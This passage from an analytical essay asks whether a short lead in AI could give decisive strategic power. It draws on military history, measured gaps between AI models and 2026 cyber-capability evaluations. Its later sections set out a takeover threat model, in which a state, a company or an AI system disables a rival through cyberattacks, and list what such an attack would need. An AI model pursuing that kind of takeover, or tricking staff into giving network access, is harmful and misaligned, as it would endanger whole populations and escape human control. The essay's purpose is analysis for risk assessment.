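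In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley turned to the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the previous 200 years. He compared three ways of measuring which side was stronger:

- GDP
- The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's share of the world's military spending, soldiers, energy use, iron and steel, urban population and total population
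- GDP multiplied by GDP per head

Both GDP and the CINC favour countries with large populations, even if most of what the people produce goes to keeping them alive. Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per head as a rough way to subtract the output used for subsistence. On that basis, China was only about 15 percent ahead of Britain in 1840, despite its much larger GDP. He found that this measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes more accurately than GDP or the CINC. It is an approximation, and economic theory does not require that particular formula.

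The political scientists Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel were even more critical of the CINC in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019). Researchers often divide one country's CINC score by the two countries' combined score to get a *capability ratio*. Carroll and Kenkel found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes ended. They used machine learning to combine the same underlying data in more complicated ways, and improved on guessing by about ten times as much as the ratio had.

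Their finding means that a simple ratio of total strength can be very misleading. It doesn't mean that resources are irrelevant, since the better predictions also came from data on resources. Most of the disputes in their data were threats and small clashes that ended without a winner, so they are better evidence about crises than about long wars.

Beckley notes that the side with fewer resources has won about half of modern wars, but he doesn't take this as proof that resources are unimportant. The record of wars hides some of their effect, because countries seldom fight when both sides can see who will win. The weaker one usually gives in. Weaker countries that do fight tend to have some other advantage, such as a greater willingness to suffer, as North Vietnam did when it outlasted the United States.

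### Biddle and the Gulf War

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks that how armies use their forces matters more than how many soldiers or how much technology they have. In *Military Power* (2004), he describes a *modern system* of fighting that European armies developed by 1918 to survive machine guns and artillery. Soldiers spread out, hide and move in small groups while others keep the enemy under fire. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold some troops in reserve. Armies that do this well can survive against much greater firepower, while those that do it badly suffer heavy losses.

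One of Biddle's examples is Operation Goodwood, in July 1944. Three British armoured divisions attacked a German line near Caen after one of the heaviest air bombardments of the war. The British had many more tanks than the Germans but sent them forward in dense columns with too little infantry. The Germans had prepared a deep defence, and the British lost several hundred tanks without breaking through.

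Beckley replies that Biddle's statistical tests were unfair to material explanations. Biddle checked whether the total size of a country's resources predicted casualty ratios, which measure how well each soldier fights. A huge, poor army can lose far more soldiers than its enemy and still win. Beckley also argues that rich countries can afford the training that Biddle's modern system requires. But this doesn't explain why Britain and France, both rich countries, fought so much worse than Germany in 1940.

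The 1991 Gulf War is the best modern test of what a large lead in quality can do. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with a ground attack that lasted about 100 hours. About 240 of the coalition's 795,000 soldiers died in combat. Beckley reports that even the best published forecasts overestimated American losses by a factor of three, and most by a factor of more than ten. American tanks could destroy Iraqi T-72s from up to 3,700 metres away. Some Iraqi shells fired from within 500 metres failed to damage American tanks, so b in Lanchester's formula was close to zero for those Iraqi crews.

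Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that advanced technology couldn't fully explain the low American losses in the 1991 Gulf War, because US Marines with much older tanks also suffered very few. Iraqi crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand showed the Americans where the tanks were and didn't stop their shells. Iraqi units also posted too few lookouts and often missed when they fired. In computer simulations of one battle, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided such mistakes. Biddle concluded that new technology had made unskilled opponents far more vulnerable, but that skilled ones could still limit the damage.

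This weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War. The coalition's technological lead produced a lopsided victory over a badly trained army, but against a good army the coalition might have suffered far heavier losses. His argument could still hold, because superintelligence might also improve training and tactics, and Biddle's simulations did not include weapons a generation beyond the coalition's.

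The Gulf War is also a weak test of whether a narrow lead can replace wealth. The American economy was dozens of times larger than Iraq's, and the coalition had five months to move its forces into place without serious interference. After winning, it left Saddam Hussein in power. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it took Baghdad in about three weeks but then spent years fighting an insurgency.

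### Production and adaptation in Ukraine

In February 2022, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a Russian invasion. According to O'Brien, Milley expected about 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian battle deaths. O'Brien blames such forecasts on a habit of counting weapons and assuming that a "great power" will know how to use them. He would look instead at the economies and societies that produce the weapons, and at whether a country and its allies can keep a campaign going.

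Anyone judging by GDP would have made the same mistake in 2022, because Russia's economy was about nine times as large as Ukraine's. Ukraine survived the first weeks mainly because its soldiers fought well and Russia's plan was poor. In the longer war, Ukraine could draw on allies whose combined GDP was more than 20 times Russia's at market exchange rates.

Those allies had far more wealth than Russia but turned little of it into weapons. In early 2024, NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery shells a month, more than twice what the United States and Europe together could make for Ukraine. More than three years into the war, Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine. Like the Soviet Union, Russia produced weapons out of proportion to its wealth, while most of Ukraine's allies kept military spending at peacetime levels.

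Small technical advantages mattered a great deal in Ukraine, but they rarely lasted. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that American satellite-guided Excalibur shells hit their targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used them. After six weeks of Russian jamming, the figure was 6 percent. Ukraine made around two million drones in 2024, many costing a few hundred dollars. When both sides learned to jam the drones' radio links, they began flying some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed.

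The naval war is better evidence for the power of a narrow lead. Ukraine had almost no working warships after the first weeks, yet by 2024 it had used missiles and explosive drone boats to sink or damage about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russia moved most of the remaining ships further east, and Ukraine reopened a route for its grain exports. The drone boats were cheap, and Russia could not quickly replace large warships. But control of the western Black Sea didn't let Ukraine drive the Russian army out of Ukrainian territory.

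A leader whose AI systems could redesign weapons faster than an opponent could learn to counter them might keep its advantage longer than either side did in Ukraine. It would still need factories that could switch to new designs every few weeks. Ukraine managed this for drones, which small workshops can assemble from commercial parts, but tanks and long-range missiles take much longer to change.

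### Leads that the war records leave out

These records contain almost no case in which a much poorer country had an overwhelming technological lead. In colonial wars, the side with a very large lead was usually also the richer one. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern rifles killed about 11,000 men and lost 49. Britain was also far richer than Sudan, so we can't tell from the battle whether Britain's weapons would have been enough without its wealth.

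The main datasets also begin in the nineteenth century or later, so they leave out the Mongols, who had a small population and little industry but used superb mounted archers to conquer much of Eurasia in the thirteenth century. They even defeated southern China, probably the richest economy in the world at the time. As in Bengal, earlier conquests provided the means for later ones, since the Mongols could by then use engineers, soldiers and ships from northern China.

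Statistics on wars would leave out an overwhelming lead if nobody dared to fight the leader. They also leave out the American nuclear monopoly, because it never led to a war with the Soviet Union. A model fitted to two centuries of wars between countries with broadly similar weapons can't predict what would happen if one side could switch off the other's radar, power stations and missiles.

The evidence strongly favours the view that lasting power needs a broad economy when wars are long and the opponents have comparable weapons. It is much weaker evidence against a quick victory with a weapon the other side can't counter, and Harrison's own account allows for one. It also gives little support to the claim that a lead must produce unusual growth before it can give decisive power. Germany's economy grew much faster than Britain's between 1933 and 1938, but the size and income of the opposing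 economies mattered more than growth once the war dragged on.

Researchers could learn more by recording the gaps in technology and income separately for each past war, then checking how often the poorer side won when it had much better weapons. They would find few cases, so military trials may be more informative about AI. The trials would need to measure how much AI-designed weapons and tactics change the ratio of losses against skilled opponents, and how much of the advantage remains after those opponents have a few months to adapt.

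## How long a lead in AI lasts

A narrow lead in AI gives little advantage unless it lasts long enough for the leader to use it. An opponent with a few months to adapt to AI-designed weapons could also use that time to copy the AI that designed them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the time a leader needs to use its lead would shrink as technology sped up, but he later found a serious mistake in his reasoning.

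### Why months might be enough

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Some people concluded that no single project could dominate, because others would always be close behind. Kokotajlo accepted the prediction but still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

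His evidence came from military history. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial age, then a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times faster.

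One reader objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel. Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade, and the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel or good enough steel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, but he conceded that he was no historian and might be wrong.

The objection also applies to AI, which might design a weapon that needs materials or machine tools nobody makes yet. This will happen more often the further its designs are ahead of existing industry. A 30-year lead in design would then be worth less than Kokotajlo's comparison suggests.

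### Counting a lead in ideas or in years

Kokotajlo also tried to explain how one project could get so far ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project publishes some of its ideas and keeps the rest secret. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the most secret ideas has the most in total. It then makes faster progress than its rivals, and its lead grows.

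In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he admitted overlooking that the same number of secret ideas gives a shorter lead when everyone's research speeds up. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 50 a year, the lead is two years. If research becomes ten times faster, the lead shrinks to about ten weeks.

Faster progress by itself doesn't help the leader. It cuts the lead needed from 30 years to 3, but it shrinks the actual lead in the same proportion, so the leader still has only a fifteenth of what it needs.

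Kokotajlo compares projects that hoard all their ideas to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He compares public research, which supplies 90 percent of the leader's new ideas in his example, to a strong wind that pushes both cars forward.

Suppose the leader gains 45 public ideas a year and discovers 5 of its own, while its rival gains only the public ones. Suppose all research then becomes ten times faster.

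| | Before the acceleration | Just after it | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's secret ideas | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Ideas the rival gains per year | 45 | 450 | 450 |
| Leader's lead in time | 27 months | 2.7 months | 4 months |

After a year the leader has half as many secret ideas again, but its lead in time has fallen by 85 percent.

### Spying at human speed

Kokotajlo's best remaining argument is that leaks and spying depend on people, who won't work 10 to 100 times faster just because AI research does. If spies can steal 50 ideas a year, they can take everything from a leader that discovers 50 a year, but only a tenth of the ideas from one that discovers 500. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company might have to guard one organisation for a year or two.

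Kokotajlo thinks this makes a decisive lead more likely than it was in the past, but he is unsure whether it outweighs the automatic shrinking of leads. A single theft could also give the thief the benefit of thousands of ideas. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and a trillion of them take up one or two terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A thief who copied them could run the model without understanding how it was made, though running many copies would still take a lot of computing power.

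### Measured leads in 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured this lag for Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the best open model and the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. On average, that date was four months earlier.

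Four months is a low estimate of the lag, because an open model could count as level while scoring somewhat lower. When Edwards and Emberson required a higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

The same conversion gives a rough idea of how far apart companies are. The scores below are for leading models from early 2026, as listed by Epoch AI.

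| Company | Model | Score | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 150.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 |

The margins of error for the four American companies overlap, so their order is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no model has held first place for as long as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. That fits Kokotajlo's corrected argument that leads shrink as progress speeds up, but the growing number of strong competitors could also explain it.

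Open models can lag closed ones by different amounts on different skills. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

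A newer result gives less reason to expect the gap to keep narrowing. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The two organisations use different cyber tests, so the gap may not have widened between July and October.

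### The United States and China

Most of the best open models are Chinese, so these measurements partly overlap with comparisons between China and the United States. Every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months.

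Other reports make the gap sound much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, as MeriTalk reported, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the Stanford percentage compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the percentage gap to 1.6 percent without changing how often either model won. The 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

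Easy tests can also hide a lead. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), an article from Bloomberg Businessweek, describes how seven American and Chinese models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $11.91, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. The price difference is a good reason for a business to choose the Chinese model, but a test that most models pass can't show which is the most capable.

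Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models on a harder test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On another test, with 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. Results like these matter more to concerns about a narrow lead than website design or Arena scores do.

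### How rivals catch up

Competitors can often reconstruct a method once they know it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that immediately understood a rival's methods would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the rival kept improving.

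Companies can also train their models on the answers of a rival's model, which is usually called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of one DeepSeek model to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks distillation can probably reduce the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. It works less well for much smaller models, and a company can only distil models it is able to use.

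Staff movement seems to help the leader more than its rivals. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. But even one researcher who leaves can take important ideas along, so a small number of departures could still have a large effect.

### What keeps the gap open

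Having less computing power is probably the main reason followers don't catch up completely. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage would normally give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes around half of that lead. This would explain the measured lag of six or seven months, but the estimate depends on how well anyone can separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own research. Anthropic claims that stopping distillation and closing loopholes in chip export controls could give the United States and its allies a lasting lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit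 commercially from both.

The gap may already be growing. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that export controls and tighter defences against distillation could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. China could later narrow the gap by making better chips itself.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. This qualifies the argument that power depends on the size of an economy, since a lead in AI seems to depend on a few scarce inputs as well as on general industrial strength.

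### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. Edwards and Emberson warn that the measurements probably understate the true gap between open and closed models, because companies sometimes keep their best systems private. Epoch AI's list, for example, includes a mathematics system that Google DeepMind had not released and that has no score.

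If an American company kept each new model private for six months while its Chinese rivals released theirs immediately, a measured lag of seven months would mean a real lag of 13. But rivals may have unreleased models too. Comparisons between the American companies are especially uncertain, since a short delay in one company's releases could change which is ahead.

Keeping a model private would also make it harder to copy. Rivals couldn't train on its answers and might not know its abilities were possible. They would have to steal the weights or make the same discoveries themselves. The leader would lose sales, but Kokotajlo responds that investors or a government might support it for several years. If AI does more of the research, the company with the most computing power could run more automated researchers than its rivals and extend its lead in private.

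### What a few months could buy

The next table multiplies the length of each lead by the speed of progress to convert it into years of industrial-age progress. Kokotajlo estimates that the leader needs about 30 such years to gain decisive power.

| Lead | 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 25 years |
| 7 months | 5.8 years | 17.5 years | 58 years |
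| 13 months | 10.8 years | 32.5 years | 108 years |

A seven-month lead would be enough only if technology advanced more than 50 times as fast as in the industrial age and the lead didn't shrink as progress sped up. Kokotajlo compared the six-month lead in his own scenario to 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress, but at 10 to 100 times that pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years.

A lead of a few months is too short for most routes to decisive power that require building things, unless the rival would need just as long to build them. It might be enough for hacking or persuasion, if either could be decisive at all.

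Growth might also turn a short lead into a long one. In Sytsma's simulations, a three-month head start was usually enough for the leader to keep pulling ahead, mainly because he assumed that AI would often improve itself. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much as China's six leading AI companies combined, which helps them buy more computing power. But Ho found in April 2026 that the overall gap in capability had changed little, though it was widening on some measures. So far, the leaders' extra income has not produced the steadily growing lead seen in Sytsma's simulations.

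A single company's lead is shorter than its country's. Based on scores for early 2026, the United States was about seven months ahead of China, but OpenAI was only two or three months ahead of Google and Anthropic. A company that tried to dominate the world would have to outpace its American competitors first, unless the government helped it or it kept a much better model secret.

A leader would also have to know that its lead was big enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down safely, nobody had a clear answer. If a government can't say how large a lead would make it safe, it has even less reason to be confident that it could disarm a nuclear power within seven months.

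The measured leads count against the narrow-lead position if the leader needs time to build weapons or win over a population. They are weaker evidence against it if the leader can attack quickly with software or if a company has kept its lead secret. The importance of chips and computing power gives some support to the view that lasting power needs a broad economy. The third position has little support so far, because the gap has not grown steadily. The most useful new evidence would be a confidential record of when each company first had a model of a given ability, kept by government testers with access to unreleased systems. It would show how much longer the real leads are than the public ones, and whether they shrink as research speeds up.

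## Whether superiority in cyber operations could be decisive

A lead of seven months is probably too short to build an arsenal, but it might be long enough for an attack that uses only software. Hacking is also among the skills AI models improved at fastest in 2026, with little visible effect on GDP. If a narrow lead could give anyone decisive power within months, it would most likely be a lead in cyber operations.

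### What AI models could do by late 2026

Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to take over the simulated network, which is small and weakly defended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a harder test, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

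| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not reported | 12 of 12 |

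Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the cyber test, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A million runs at that price would cost about 0.0005 percent of American GDP, so a government could attack on an enormous scale with no noticeable effect on the national accounts.

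The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff responded to the intrusion, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought the newest models might be able to break into some British company networks unaided.

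OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

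AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The estimate is uncertain for the newest models, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more and these models solved nearly all of them. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a somewhat longer doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

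In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber ability it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

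Anthropic kept its Mythos models from the public in April because it thought no company had good enough safeguards against misuse. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before others had similar models. It added about 150 more in June (Anthropic 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*). In October it replaced this arrangement with three levels of access and began vetting members of the least restricted level together with the US government (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). AISI's results don't settle that, since they measure whether a model can complete an attack.

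### What a decisive cyber advantage would require

Disabling a state is much harder than breaking into one company. The attacker would need access to the systems that run the rival's armed forces, and probably also to its infrastructure and AI companies, or the rival could recover. Some military systems have no internet connection. Many are custom-built, so the attacker can't easily practise on a copy.

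The attacks would have to succeed at about the same time, because the first would alert the rival. Suppose the attacker had to disable 20 systems and had a 95 percent chance of disabling each one. If those chances were independent, all 20 attacks would succeed only 36 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, but that is too few to establish a 95 percent success rate. By the usual statistical standard, its true rate could be as low as 78 percent, which would give it less than a 1 percent chance of 20 successes in a row. If the systems shared software, the attacker might get into all of them through one flaw, but the rival could then protect them all by fixing it.

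The damage would also have to last. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, and most were working again within about a week. A deliberate attacker could slow recovery by destroying data and interfering with repairs. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world. The shipping company Maersk took about ten days to rebuild its network. An attacker who wanted more than a disruption would need forces ready to act before the victims recovered. A large state might have them, but a company or an AI system acting alone probably wouldn't.

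Finally, the rival must be unable or unwilling to hit back. Hackers can sometimes hide who they are, but a government whose power grid and military communications failed at the same time would suspect only a few attackers. It might also fear that a nuclear attack was coming. Whether hackers could also disable its nuclear forces is a separate question.

### Gartzke, Lindsay and Slayton on the limits of hacking

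Political scientists doubted that hacking could win wars long before AI systems could hack. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argued that hacking is a poor substitute for military force because the damage is temporary. Once the victim repairs its systems, the balance of power returns to what it was, unless the attacker has used the interruption to do something permanent, such as seize territory. Hacking is therefore most useful to states that are already strong.

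More skilled labour would only partly overcome this limit. AI might attack each system again as soon as engineers repaired it, while human hackers couldn't keep that up across a whole country. But someone would still have to occupy the territory or disarm the soldiers. Gartzke also thought that hacking was badly suited to blackmail, because a threat that reveals the method of attack helps the victim block it. However, an attacker who knew of thousands of secret flaws could reveal a few and still have many left.

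The most famous case is Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but its production of enriched uranium kept rising. The attackers needed detailed intelligence about the plant, reportedly tested the program on real centrifuges, and had to get it into a network without an internet connection. They also limited the damage to avoid discovery. Jon Lindsay's study of the case, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), concluded that such attacks were harder than people assumed and gave strong states a modest extra advantage over weak ones.

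AI could do much of the programming that Stuxnet required and might work out a plant's design from stolen documents. It would still need equipment to practise on, or a very accurate simulation. It would also need a way into the isolated network, though it might persuade or trick an employee into providing one. An attacker that wanted to remain hidden would have to limit its attacks, however skilled it was.

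In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton objects to the common claim that cyberspace favours attackers. She argues that the balance between offense and defense exists only for a particular operation and depends on what each side spends and stands to gain. By her estimate, Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But both sides probably valued the outcome about a hundred times more than they spent, so a cost advantage was unlikely to affect their decisions.

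Slayton attributes most successful attacks to badly managed defences and attackers' usually simpler goals. Both depend heavily on skilled labour, so AI should change her conclusions more than Gartzke's. It would make precise attacks cheaper, but it would also help defenders who now lack experts. It is less clear that AI would get organisations to replace old equipment they have put up with for years. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blamed such neglect when he warned in November 2026 of a coming rise in cyber incidents. He said attackers had no new methods but could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a vast scale (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*).

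### Hacking in the war in Ukraine

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine has been the best test of hacking in a major war. On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. Ukraine had other means of communication, and terminals for the Starlink satellite network began arriving within days.

Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) that destructive hacking might have helped Russia's initial invasion modestly but did negligible damage after that. He blamed a shortage of Russian cyber forces, weaknesses in Russia's other institutions, and exceptional defensive work by Ukraine and its partners. AI could remove the shortage, which might matter a great deal, because Russia couldn't keep up the pace of cyberattacks it set in the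 first weeks. AI would be less help to an army that failed to exploit the disruption from those attacks, and Ukraine's partners would have AI as well.

Even a very successful attack had little military effect. In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers. They had been in the network for at least seven months. Kyivstar restored most services within about a week, and Ukrainian officials said the attack barely affected military communications.

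Lennart Maschmeyer offers a more general explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which draws on Russian operations in Ukraine before the invasion. He argues that hackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. NotPetya did enormous damage, but it also hit Russian companies. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was better controlled, but it took a long time to prepare and cut off about 225,000 customers for no more than six hours. Russian missiles and drones later knocked out around half of Ukraine's generating capacity.

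AI would probably improve speed the most. Control may be harder to improve, because an attacker often can't know how an unfamiliar system will fail until it attacks. But none of the attackers in these studies was years ahead of its victim, so Ukraine is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws and repair them before anyone exploits them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that when both sides start searching harder, the attacker gains at first, because an attacker needs a flaw the defender has missed and most flaws are still undiscovered. Once both have found nearly all of them, more searching favours the defender.

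A simple version of their model also shows how much repairs matter. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Each side independently finds a share p of them, and the defender repairs a share r of its discoveries in time. The number of flaws the attacker can use is

100 × p × (1 − rp)

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair everything they find | Half | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
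| 50% | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 84 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 92 |

If defenders repair less than half of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker.

Early figures show a low rate of repair. By October 2026, Anthropic and 33 organisations had found over 135,000 flaws with Mythos models, but software makers had released only about 9,300 patches, or 7 percent as many (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*). VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 repairs among 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records (VulnCheck 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*). Those records leave out repairs that Glasswing members made to their own products, and some of the findings are duplicates or mistakes. Many others are minor, so the share of dangerous flaws repaired may be higher.

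The delay comes mainly from people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds takes two weeks on average to patch, and some volunteers who maintain free software asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Organisations that control their own code can move faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, and British government pilots found and fixed more than 1,000 in official systems. But a patch only works once people install it, which can take years in a power station.

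VulnCheck's count also gives a very rough idea of how far the search has gone. If two sides search independently, the share of one side's discoveries that the other already knows about estimates p. About 4 percent of Anthropic's findings are labeled duplicates. The true overlap could be several times higher, because Anthropic has checked only some of its findings, but even 20 percent would be in the range where more searching helps attackers.

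The overlap between the software flaws that different searchers find seems to be growing. Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because other AI models are increasingly likely to find the same ones. An attacker who stockpiled flaws for a single large attack would then lose them faster and have to keep finding replacements.

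Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defence would keep pace with attack. He objected that *AI 2027* gives its leading AI extraordinary powers but leaves everyone else's defences much as they are today. He thought other people would use increasingly capable AI to make their own systems more secure.

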